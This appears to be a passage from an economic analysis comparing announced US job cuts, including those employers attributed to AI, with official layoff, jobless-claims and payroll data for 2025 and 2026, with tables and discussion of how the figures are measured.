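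The bill went to the Senate's labor committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). House members introduced their own version in June 2026, and Giella still described the legislation as pending on December 3.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026) counted six bills on AI and jobs introduced in the year to March 2026. One of them, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff and would add questions about AI to federal surveys. Its sponsors were still seeking support at a July hearing.

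Mandatory reports would cover far more employers than press announcements do, but they would still depend on employers' own accounts. At the same hearing, Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked Congress to set standard definitions so that employers' answers would be comparable. Without them, Amazon, Workday and Montefiore could each give a different answer depending on whether "due to AI" includes money moved to AI projects, work that AI might do later, or software with some AI in it. Andy Challenger expects new rules to make companies more careful about what they announce, which could make his firm's count less informative.

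Surveys so far have mostly asked companies about their plans. In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2025, about 40% of employers expected to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks. Fortune (2026) cited this figure alongside the 4.5% share as a sign of what companies were saying. The two aren't directly comparable, because the survey figure is the share of employers that expected to make cuts, regardless of their size or how many jobs they planned to cut, while Challenger's figure is a share of the job cuts announced in one year.

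To rely less on employers' stated reasons, Palagashvili suggested linking companies' survey answers about their AI use to records of their hiring and wages, and adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Researchers could then compare companies that use AI with similar ones that do not, and see which occupations shrank, even where employers left jobs unfilled without announcing it.

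## What official data showed about actual layoffs in 2025

US employers laid off or discharged 21.2 million workers in 2025, up 6% from 20.0 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). The 1,206,374 job cuts they announced in 2025 equal 5.7% of that total. The 1,170,821 cuts announced from January through November equal about 6% of layoffs and discharges in those months.

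These percentages compare the sizes of two totals and do not measure the share of layoffs that employers had announced. Some announced cuts never became layoffs, and the official figure includes firings for cause and the end of seasonal jobs, which employers rarely announce.

The layoff figures here are the revised ones the Bureau published in March 2026. The revision added about 320,000 layoffs to the monthly estimates for 2025, more than all the cuts Challenger attributed to DOGE Actions.

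### Announced cuts and layoffs over the year

Announced cuts rose 58% from 2024 to 2025, while layoffs rose 6%. Much of the gap arises because announced cuts equaled only 3.8% of layoffs in 2024. If employers had carried out all 445,016 additional cuts announced in 2025 as layoffs, the national total would have risen by 2.2%.

Layoffs rose by 1,225,000 in 2025, nearly three times the increase in announced cuts, so most of the rise probably came from dismissals that Challenger did not count. Outside government, employers announced about 175,000 more cuts than in 2024 and laid off about 1,173,000 more people.

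The layoff rate rose from about 1.06% of employment a month to 1.12% between the two years, but the Bureau rounded both figures to 1.1%.

| Month of 2025 | Announced cuts | Layoffs and discharges | Change in payroll jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 49,795 | 1,738,000 | −48,000 |
| February | 172,017 | 1,867,000 | +42,000 |
| March | 275,240 | 1,595,000 | +67,000 |
| April | 105,441 | 1,818,000 | +108,000 |
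| May | 93,816 | 1,671,000 | +13,000 |
| June | 47,999 | 1,843,000 | −20,000 |
| July | 62,075 | 1,772,000 | +64,000 |
| August | 85,979 | 1,832,000 | −70,000 |
| September | 54,064 | 1,816,000 | +76,000 |
| October | 153,074 | 1,891,000 | −140,000 |
| November | 71,321 | 1,660,000 | +41,000 |
| December | 35,553 | 1,666,000 | −17,000 |

Unlike Challenger, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its figures for the time of year. The payroll figures come from the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026), except for December's, which the Bureau revised a month later.

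March had the most announced cuts of any month in 2025 but the fewest actual layoffs. Most of the cuts announced that month were federal, and federal workers mainly left later, by resigning or retiring. Federal layoffs and discharges rose only from 74,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, while quits rose from 181,000 to 280,000 and other separations, such as retirements and transfers, rose from 130,000 to 244,000.

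In retail, too, announced cuts were a poor match for actual layoffs. Announced cuts more than doubled, but layoffs fell slightly, from 1,998,000 to 1,978,000. A few bankrupt chains can account for most of the announced cuts, while the industry lays off about 2 million people in an ordinary year.

### Whether the October spike appeared

Layoffs reached their highest level of 2025 in October, when employers announced 153,074 cuts. The timing is probably a coincidence, because October's layoffs were only 24,000 above February's and seem to have been high in different industries from those that announced the cuts.

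Layoffs fell by 231,000 in November, and leisure, hospitality, health care and social assistance accounted for 141,000 of the drop. Transportation, warehousing, utilities and information, which cover UPS and many technology companies, accounted for only 9,000. Some of Amazon's office staff may be counted in other industries, but the company's 14,000 announced cuts were too few to explain much of the difference.

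Layoffs stayed low into early 2026. November and December 2025 had the fewest since March, and February's total of 1,721,000 was 8% lower than a year earlier, according to YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges* (2026).

First-time claims for unemployment benefits fell too. They averaged 234,000 a week in September, 227,000 in October, 222,000 in November, 219,000 in December and 212,000 in January, based on the revised weekly figures in the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026). The highest weekly total in those five months was 259,000, in the week ending September 6, well before the October announcements.

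The shutdown stopped the Department of Labor from publishing its weekly reports between October 2 and November 13, but the department later released the missing figures. These headline claims leave out former federal employees, who file under a separate program. Claims under that program reached 5,719 in the week ending November 8, compared with 615 a year earlier, according to *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2025). Furloughed workers probably filed many of them, since the weekly number had fallen to 643 by early March.

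The unemployment rate rose from 4.0% in January 2025 to 4.5% in November, then fell to 4.4% in December and 4.3% in January 2026. October has no rate because the government shutdown prevented the survey. People who had lost a job or finished a temporary one accounted for only about a third of the increase in unemployment between January and November. About half came from people returning to the labor force who had not yet found work.

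Payrolls fell by 140,000 in October, the largest monthly loss of the year. Federal resignations explain this loss better than the job cuts announced that month. About 100,000 federal workers who had taken the deferred resignation offer left the payroll on September 30, so October was the first month the employment count excluded them.

#### Two possible traces in transportation

Layoffs in transportation, warehousing and utilities rose from 107,000 in November to 177,000 in December, then fell back to 122,000 in January. Hires in the same industries also rose in December, by 95,000, so the increase in layoffs looks more like turnover among holiday workers than a permanent reduction. Although the increase came about two months after UPS published its figures, roughly the length of a WARN notice period, it can't include workers from the 34,000 operational positions that UPS had eliminated before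 October.

Transportation and warehousing lost 58,900 payroll jobs in November. Layoffs in the wider sector that includes utilities did not rise that month, but hires fell by 40,000. Weak holiday hiring is therefore a more likely cause of the job losses than layoffs.

The loss may also be smaller than it looked. The Bureau's payroll survey showed transportation and warehousing losing 157,000 jobs between February 2025 and February 2026. Each year the Bureau checks the survey against tax records that cover nearly all employers. In August 2026 its preliminary check added 135,000 jobs to the industry's March 2026 estimate, according to Continuum Economics' *U.S. March 2026 Non-Farm Payroll Benchmark Revised Down by a Marginal 79k*. Most of the decline could therefore disappear when the Bureau makes the revision final in February 2027.

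### Why the announcements left so little trace

Nearly a third of October's announced cuts were at UPS, where most of the affected workers had already left. The other cuts, about 105,000, could still have affected the official data. Employers may also spread cuts over years, as HP planned to do with those it announced in November.

Many departures are not officially layoffs. Under the Bureau's definitions, an employee who accepts a buyout and resigns has quit, and a retirement is an "other separation." An employer can also cut a job without a layoff by leaving it unfilled after someone leaves. UPS made its cuts largely in these ways.

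Some of the announced cuts are to jobs abroad. Challenger's count may include them, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys workplaces only in the 50 states and the District of Columbia.

Notice periods and severance pay cause further delays. Official statistics count workers on paid leave as employed, so someone who gets 60 days' notice with pay enters the layoff figures only when the 60 days end. In many states, severance pay can then delay or reduce unemployment benefits, and a worker who finds another job in the meantime may never file a claim.

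Even without these complications, the October spike would be hard to see in initial claims. If employers had turned all the remaining 105,000 cuts into US layoffs, spread evenly over six months, and every worker had claimed benefits, claims would have been about 4,000 a week higher. From September through January, they typically rose or fell by about 10,000 from one week to the next.

The monthly layoff estimates are also too imprecise to settle the question. Announced cuts rose by 99,010 between September and October, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised some of its 2025 monthly figures by about as much, raising August's layoffs by 107,000 and lowering December's by 96,000. The revisions reduced December's increase in layoffs from 61,000 to 6,000. The original increase could have been taken as evidence that October's announcements had led to layoffs.

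Most layoffs also happen at employers that Challenger doesn't follow. In October, workplaces with fewer than 50 employees accounted for 49% of private layoffs, although some of them belong to large companies.

### How hiring weakened

The number of jobs changes by the difference between hires and separations, which are all the ways people leave a job. The table breaks down that difference for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figure for hires is the 2025 figure plus the published decline.

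| Annual flow | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 64.5 million | 63.0 million | −1.5 million |
| Quits | 39.3 million | 38.0 million | −1.3 million |
| Layoffs and discharges | 20.0 million | 21.2 million | +1.2 million |
| Other separations | 3.8 million | 3.5 million | −0.2 million |
| Hires minus all separations | 1.5 million | 0.2 million | −1.3 million |

Layoffs rose by almost as much as quits fell, so slightly fewer people left their jobs in 2025 than in 2024. The slowdown in job growth came entirely from the drop in hiring.

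The additional layoffs could still have done real harm, because laid-off workers often don't have another job or a plan, as people who quit usually do. The annual totals don't show whether employers hired less because fewer people quit and needed replacing, or whether people stayed in their jobs because few employers were hiring. Both probably happened.

AM 920 The Answer's *US filings for jobless aid tick up last week to 210,000* described the labor market as "low-hire, low-fire." It attributed the slower hiring to uncertainty over tariffs and the lingering effects of high interest rates. In such a market, unemployment can rise even when few people file new claims, because people without jobs take longer to find one.

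The unemployment benefits data fit that description. The Labor Department first reported that 1,974,000 people were receiving benefits in the week ending November 8, the most in four years, and later revised the number to 1,949,000. There were 228,000 new claims that week, which is an ordinary number. The number of people unemployed for at least 27 weeks rose by 386,000 in the year to January 2026, to 1.8 million.

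Payroll growth in 2025 was much weaker than first estimated. In February 2026, after checking its survey against tax records for March 2025, the Bureau cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Employers had added 1.46 million in 2024. Job growth in 2025 was the weakest since 2003, excluding the recession years 2008, 2009 and 2020, according to the National Association of Home Builders (2026). In March 2026, the Bureau changed December's gain of 48,000 to a loss of 17,000, which lowers the year's growth to 116,000.

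The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of the number of jobs in December 2025 by 1,029,000. It also lowered its estimate for the start of the year by 626,000, so the revision reduced job growth during 2025 by only 403,000. The Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025* makes the revision to that year's growth look larger than it was.

The next revision looks small, at 79,000 fewer jobs in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026). Continuum Economics expects the Bureau to lower its payroll figures for the middle of 2025 and raise those for the fourth quarter. That would make the months around the October announcements look better than they do now.

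### Whether announcements and notices predict job losses

The most detailed research on early signs of layoffs uses WARN notices. *Using Advance Layoff Notices as a Labor Market Indicator* (Krolikowski, Lunsford and Yang, 2019) describes a database of these notices that begins in 1990. Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, built it with a colleague by copying notices from state government websites, asking state officials for others and recovering older records.

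Krolikowski and Lunsford (2024) found in *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss* that, within states, the number of workers named in these notices rose before increases in initial unemployment claims and the unemployment rate, and before falls in private employment. The relationships were strongest one and two months ahead, as expected given the legal requirement of 60 days' notice.

The economists combined state records of different lengths into a national measure using a dynamic factor model, which estimates the movement many series have in common. This measure moved closely with official layoff data. They also estimated a vector autoregression, which predicts each of several series from the past values of all of them. In that model, changes in the notices came before changes in unemployment and job separations.

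Because a series can fit the past well but forecast poorly, Krolikowski and Lunsford also tested forecasts that used only data from before the period being forecast. Adding the notices improved the forecasts of the unemployment rate.

WARN notices can give early warning of wider layoffs, although Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, found that they account for only 1% to 6% of the official total. The law makes large employers disclose their layoff plans early, and these employers respond to many of the same conditions as small ones, such as weak demand or expensive credit.

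This is encouraging for the Challenger count, whose total is also small compared with the official one. But Challenger's entries are much less precise about where and when people will leave, so the Cleveland results may not apply to them.

The direct evidence on Challenger's figures is a Granger test by an economist at Econbrowser, in which past quarterly totals of announced cuts improved forecasts of actual layoffs. The economist found it hard to tell from a graph alone whether announcements or layoffs moved first. A statistically significant improvement can be small, and a test of quarterly totals does not show whether the figure for a single month, such as October, helps predict layoffs.

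It is unclear whether layoffs followed announced cuts in 2025 with the lag that Econbrowser found. Announced cuts peaked at 497,052 in the first quarter, and layoffs then rose from 5.20 million in that quarter to 5.33 million in the second and 5.42 million in the third, which is consistent with such a lag. But more than half of the first-quarter cuts were in government, where few people were laid off, so the announcements can't have caused much of the increase. Layoffs fell to 5.22 million in the fourth quarter, even though announced cuts rose.

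### The case that the announcements were informative

An employer that announces job cuts expects to need fewer workers, so it will probably also hire less and leave more vacancies unfilled, even in departments where it dismisses nobody. Announcements could therefore be a better sign of weak hiring than of coming layoffs. Hiring changed more than any other part of the labor market in 2025.

Job openings fell from 7.17 million in October to 6.85 million in November and 6.55 million in December. In transportation, warehousing and utilities, they fell 35% in November, from 412,000 to 268,000. But openings had also been falling earlier in the year, and the national number recovered to 6.95 million in January. The timing fits the argument but doesn't show that the companies announcing job cuts were the ones that stopped recruiting.

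The yearly totals of announced cuts and actual layoffs both rose in 2025. The largest increase in layoffs was in professional and business services, where they rose from 4.75 million to 5.50 million. That group includes the staffing and cleaning firms that Challenger counts under services, where announced cuts also rose sharply. The official figures are consistent with Andy Challenger's view that companies cut their vendors first, but the group also includes law firms, engineers and corporate head offices.

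Announced layoffs may also show up in data for particular industries before they affect the national figures. Employ America, an economic policy group, found this pattern in an earlier wave of white-collar layoffs, when job losses were beginning to appear among narrow groups of workers while the national data still looked strong.

Something similar may have happened after Verizon announced more than 13,000 cuts in November 2025. The information industry, which includes telecommunications, had been losing about 5,000 jobs a month. It then lost 6,000 in December, 19,000 in January and 11,000 in February. Losses of that size are noticeable in an industry that normally lays off about 40,000 people a month, but they are too small to stand out among the economy's roughly 1.7 million monthly layoffs.

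## January to November 2026, when cuts fell and the AI share rose

US employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January through November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. They attributed 142,393 of them to AI, 160% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). AI's share of all announced cuts rose from 4.7% to 20.6%.

| Month | All cuts, 2025 | All cuts, 2026 | Change | AI cuts, 2026 | AI share, 2026 |
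|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 49,795 | 108,435 | +118% | 7,624 | 7.0% |
| February | 172,017 | 48,307 | −72% | 4,680 | 9.7% |
| March | 275,240 | 60,620 | −78% | 15,341 | 25.3% |
| April | 105,441 | 83,387 | −21% | 21,490 | 25.8% |
| May | 93,816 | 97,006 | +3% | 38,579 | 39.8% |
| June | 47,999 | 45,849 | −4% | 14,029 | 30.6% |
| July | 62,075 | 33,429 | −46% | 10,970 | 32.8% |
| August | 85,979 | 52,881 | −38% | 3,462 | 6.5% |
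| September | 54,064 | 43,281 | −20% | about 3,950 | about 9% |
| October | 153,074 | 43,994 | −71% | about 1,275 | about 3% |
| November | 71,321 | 75,321 | +6% | 20,992 | 27.9% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% | 142,393 | 20.6% |

The AI figures for September and October are estimates. Employers had attributed 116,175 cuts to AI by the end of August, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). Subtracting those cuts and November's 20,992 from the eleven-month AI total leaves 5,226 for September and October. 中财网 put November's figure at more than 16 times October's, so October had at most 1,312. February's 4,680 comes from subtracting the figures for January, March, April and May from the 87,714 AI cuts that Blumenfeld reported through May.

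Some outlets misprinted April's total, which was 83,387. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* gave it as 88,387 and said that AI accounted for 26% of the cuts. The 21,490 cuts attributed to AI are 26% of 83,387 but 24% of 88,387, so the percentage came from the correct total. CME Group's (2026) total of 300,749 for January through April also fits only 83,387.

Employers announced more cuts in January than in any January since 2009. UPS announced 30,000 of them and Amazon 16,000, together 42% of the total. Challenger attributed only 7,624 cuts to AI that month, so it can't have put either company's full total in that category. It probably put UPS's cuts under Contract Loss, which had 38,755 cuts by the end of June, compared with 16,797 in all of 2025. In October 2025, it had probably put UPS's cuts under Cost-Cutting and Amazon's under AI, so both companies seem to have changed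 category between the two rounds.

Announced cuts dropped sharply after May. In September, Andy Challenger said companies were waiting to see what would happen as they considered high energy costs, a war in Iran, an interest rate increase and rising health care costs (Taborda, 2026, *US Job Cuts Rise in August*). In October, he called the situation a "low-fire environment". The lull ended in November, when employers announced 75,321 cuts, the most for that month since 2022.

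### How far the total fell

Most of the decline from 2025 came from the end of the mass federal cuts. Challenger's table of reasons for 2026 no longer includes DOGE Actions, and announced government job cuts fell by 92%.

| January–November | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 38,161 | 308,091 | 23,794 | −92% |
| All other employers | 684,405 | 862,730 | 668,716 | −22% |
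| Total | 722,566 | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

Government accounts for 59% of the decline. Companies and nonprofits announced 194,014 fewer cuts than in 2025, but their decline was not steady through the year. In April, Andy Challenger said that without the federal layoffs, 2026 was closely following the pattern of 2025, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. Through August, cuts outside government were down 15%.

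The fall reached 22% by November mainly because employers had announced so many cuts in October 2025. October accounts for more than half of the decline outside government. Leaving that month out of both years reduces the decline to 13%.

Announced job cuts fell by 77% in both retail and warehousing, and these two industries together account for nearly three-quarters of the net decline outside government. In retail, the store closings and bankruptcies of early 2025 did not recur on the same scale. Employers across all industries attributed 9,667 cuts to bankruptcy through August 2026, compared with about 35,200 in February 2025 alone.

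Warehousing cuts fell partly because Challenger counted UPS's January cuts under transportation, where cuts rose 172%, to 45,685. Combined cuts in the two industries fell 39%, from roughly 110,000 to 67,040. Removing UPS from both years leaves the overall decline outside government at 22%.

Announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 were 4% lower than in the same months of 2024, and cuts outside government were 2% lower. By this measure, cuts returned to about their 2024 level after an exceptional 2025.

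Employers changed the reasons they gave for cuts. They attributed only about 12,600 cuts to AI in all of 2024, so cuts for other reasons were more than a fifth lower in 2026 than in 2024.

Announced hiring recovered somewhat. Hiring plans were up 36% through November, as Blumenfeld reported, although much of any year's total consists of seasonal jobs.

### Why the AI share more than quadrupled

AI's share of announced cuts rose in 2026 both because employers attributed more cuts to AI and because they announced fewer cuts for other reasons. AI-attributed cuts rose by 87,699, while all other cuts fell by about half, from 1,116,127 to 550,117. The table shows what the AI share would have been if only one of these totals had changed.

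| Scenario, January–November | AI cuts | All other cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 as published | 54,694 | 1,116,127 | 4.7% |
| Only AI cuts change | 142,393 | 1,116,127 | 11.3% |
| Only other cuts change | 54,694 | 550,117 | 9.0% |
| 2026 as published | 142,393 | 550,117 | 20.6% |

The AI share rose 15.9 percentage points because employers attributed more cuts to AI and announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Neither change alone would have brought the share much above 11%. How much each contributed depends on which one the calculation changes first. Averaged over both orders, the increase in cuts attributed to AI accounts for 9.1 points of the rise (57%) and the decrease in other cuts for 6.8 points (43%).

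Without government jobs, the AI share rose from 6.3% to 21.3%, assuming that no government employer cited AI. By the same calculation, about 69% of that rise came from more AI citations. Most of the increase in the share therefore came from employers naming AI for more cuts, but the end of the federal cuts made it look larger.

A change in how Challenger sorted technology-related cuts may also have contributed. Challenger attributed 20,219 cuts to "Technological Update (possibly AI)" in 2025 but only 12 through August 2026, when a new category, "Technological Update (automation)", had 1,353. Adding both categories to AI in each year reduces the increase from 160% to about 92%, though the 2026 figure leaves out any cuts in the two technology categories from September to November. The combined total isn't affected by cuts moving between categories, but it may include UPS job cuts in 2025 that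 had little to do with AI.

Amazon's cuts affect the comparison in the opposite direction. If Challenger wrongly attributed 30,000 Amazon cuts to AI in October 2025, the 2025 figure falls to 24,694 and AI-attributed cuts rose almost sixfold.

The share of cuts attributed to AI also varied widely during the year. Employers cited AI for 31% of their cuts from March through July, when it was the leading reason every month, but for 6% from August through October.

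By the end of November, AI may no longer have been the year's leading reason for job cuts. Through August, AI accounted for 116,175 cuts and Market/Economic Conditions for 105,335. In November, economic conditions accounted for a third of all cuts, or about 25,000. That category would have overtaken AI with only about 12,000 more cuts in September and October combined, and it had averaged over 13,000 a month through August.

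### From technology companies to Procter & Gamble

In the spring, most of the cuts attributed to AI came from technology companies. 中财网 reports that the payments company Block, the social media company Snap and the software maker Atlassian blamed AI for large layoffs in 2026. Technology companies announced 38,242 cuts in May, the most since August 2024. Financial technology companies, which Challenger counts separately, announced 5,731 cuts that month and attributed most of them to AI.

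Technology cuts rose much less over the year than job cuts attributed to AI. The industry announced 178,450 cuts through November, 24,914 more than in 2025. In July, Andy Challenger still described AI-related cuts outside the industry as limited. Technology companies must therefore have attributed far fewer cuts to other reasons than they had the year before. As in 2025, this could reflect a change in the work or a change in how companies explained the cuts.

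By November, employers well beyond technology were citing AI for job cuts. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts in total that month, so at least 14,043 of the 20,992 AI cuts, or 67%, came from other industries. Andy Challenger said consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a story from The Hill carried by Inland News Today.

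Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, the most the industry has announced in any month on Challenger's record. Allstate was planning to reduce its staff as part of an AI efficiency program. But even if every technology and insurance cut was in the AI category, at least 8,332 of the cuts in that category must have come from other industries.

Procter & Gamble is the most likely source, because its plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030 relies on automation. If the plan accounts for about 15,000 of November's cuts in consumer products and Challenger counted all of them under AI, other employers announced only about 6,000 AI cuts, or about 10% of their total for the month.

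The plan also shows that announced cuts can take years to carry out. If spread evenly until the end of 2030, its 15,000 departures would average about 300 a month. Inland News Today reported that employers "shed" 75,321 jobs in November, which wrongly implies that all the announced cuts had already happened.

Challenger has become more open about how it counts such plans. In a note in its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), Challenger, Gray & Christmas explains that employers announce some reductions as a range or over several years, and that it "records the announced figure". This confirms that the firm does not spread a plan over time, but the note does not specify which end of a range the firm uses.

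It is also unclear whether Procter & Gamble's plan belongs under AI. Factories used automation long before generative AI, and Challenger now has a separate category for automation. The company had also contributed to the 10,057 cuts that made consumer products the leading industry for cuts in August. The AI category had only 3,462 cuts across the whole economy that month, so at least 6,595 of the consumer products cuts were for other reasons. Challenger does not explain in its reports whether the November plan includes any jobs it had already counted in August.

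### The argument that AI spending displaces payroll

Technology companies announced 33,361 cuts in April. CME Group reported Andy Challenger's argument that the money for individual jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. In June he said technology companies were automating some roles but also "reallocating budgets toward new capabilities", according to Blumenfeld.

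A company that wants to spend more on computing equipment, software and AI specialists may find the money by cutting payroll, one of its largest costs. It can drop a project and dismiss the people working on it without expecting software to take over their tasks. AI would then be a real reason for the layoffs, but the layoffs would be weak evidence of what AI can do.

This would also weaken Oxford Economics' objection about slow productivity growth, because a company that cuts staff to pay for AI may not become more productive right away, or at all.

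Hiring plans give the argument some support. In May, technology companies announced plans to hire 11,250 people, more than any other industry, while also announcing 38,242 cuts. Through August they planned 19,751 hires and 155,126 cuts. They were evidently still willing to pay for some kinds of workers, but the hires equal only 13% of the cuts, so most of the savings must have gone elsewhere.

There is no direct evidence that the savings went to AI. Companies rarely disclose which cut paid for which investment, and large companies can also fund investments from profits or borrowing. Companies that had overhired might have made the same cuts anyway. Investors can also reward companies for mentioning AI. CBS News cites the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI.

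If companies cut jobs to free up money for AI, they might hire again once that spending slows. They would have less reason to rehire if software had taken over the work.

Challenger's AI category does not separate the two. The Visa cuts the firm counted there could be either kind. In 2025 it apparently left out Workday's cuts, although Workday was moving resources toward AI. If the firm now includes such cuts, part of the increase since 2025 comes from a broader definition.

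Lightcast, which analyzes job postings and other labor market data, objected in October that the data showed no mass replacement of workers by AI. *Human Resources Director* reported the objection under a headline contrasting it with the 112,713 AI-attributed cuts Challenger had counted through July. Both firms also said a company's plan must specify which work AI changes.

Procter & Gamble at least identifies the part of its business where it expects to need fewer people, while Visa's expectation that AI would reshape work is much vaguer. Naming the work AI is expected to do would not prove that AI can do it. It would still be a useful test, because outsiders could later check whether the company had hired new people for the same tasks.

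Lightcast's objection is stronger against predictions of mass unemployment than against Challenger's count. The 142,393 AI-attributed cuts equal about 0.09% of US payroll jobs, still too few to show up in national data. Andy Challenger himself said in July that AI was "shifting the labor market" but "not dismantling it".

### Official data in 2026

The official figures available in early December showed a labor market with few layoffs. Initial claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in a week, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). The number of payroll jobs has more than doubled since then, which makes the low count more striking. Claims had averaged 212,000 a week in January 2026.

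Weekly claims can be erratic around holidays such as Thanksgiving, but the economist Ben Ayres, cited by 24/7 Wall St., thinks the trend over 2026 points to low layoffs and rising job openings.

Low jobless claims do not contradict the AI figures. The 142,393 cuts average about 3,000 a week over eleven months. Even if every cut had been a US layoff followed immediately by a claim, these would have made up less than 2% of the weekly total. The low number does rule out layoffs, from any cause, on a scale large enough to raise claims nationally.

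Hiring had improved as well. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, far more than analysts expected, and the unemployment rate was 4.1%, according to the November 6 government report cited in *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026). The rate had been 4.5% in November 2025. October's gain was larger than the revised total of 116,000 jobs for all of 2025, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics may still revise the October figure. ADP's estimate for November was weaker, at 76,000 new private jobs.

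WARN notices gave little sign that November's announcements would lead to many layoffs by the end of the year. Blake found notices covering more than 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs in December, though these probably leave out many smaller layoffs. The ice cream maker Dreyer's accounted for 2,346 of those workers and the cable company Comcast for 875.

Data on the information industry are less reassuring. The industry was losing about 8,000 jobs a month as of August, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026). It was losing about 5,000 a month before the Verizon layoffs of late 2025. The industry includes data processing companies, which may well have cut jobs because of AI, but also publishers and broadcasters, which have been shrinking for other reasons.

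Pay in the industry was still rising quickly, with average hourly earnings in August 5.2% higher than a year earlier. Employers may have been competing for the workers they still wanted, including AI specialists. The average would also rise if they had mostly cut or stopped hiring lower-paid junior staff, even if nobody who stayed got a raise. The second explanation is plausible because, according to research summarized by 中财网, AI has affected workers early in their careers more than others, without causing mass unemployment.
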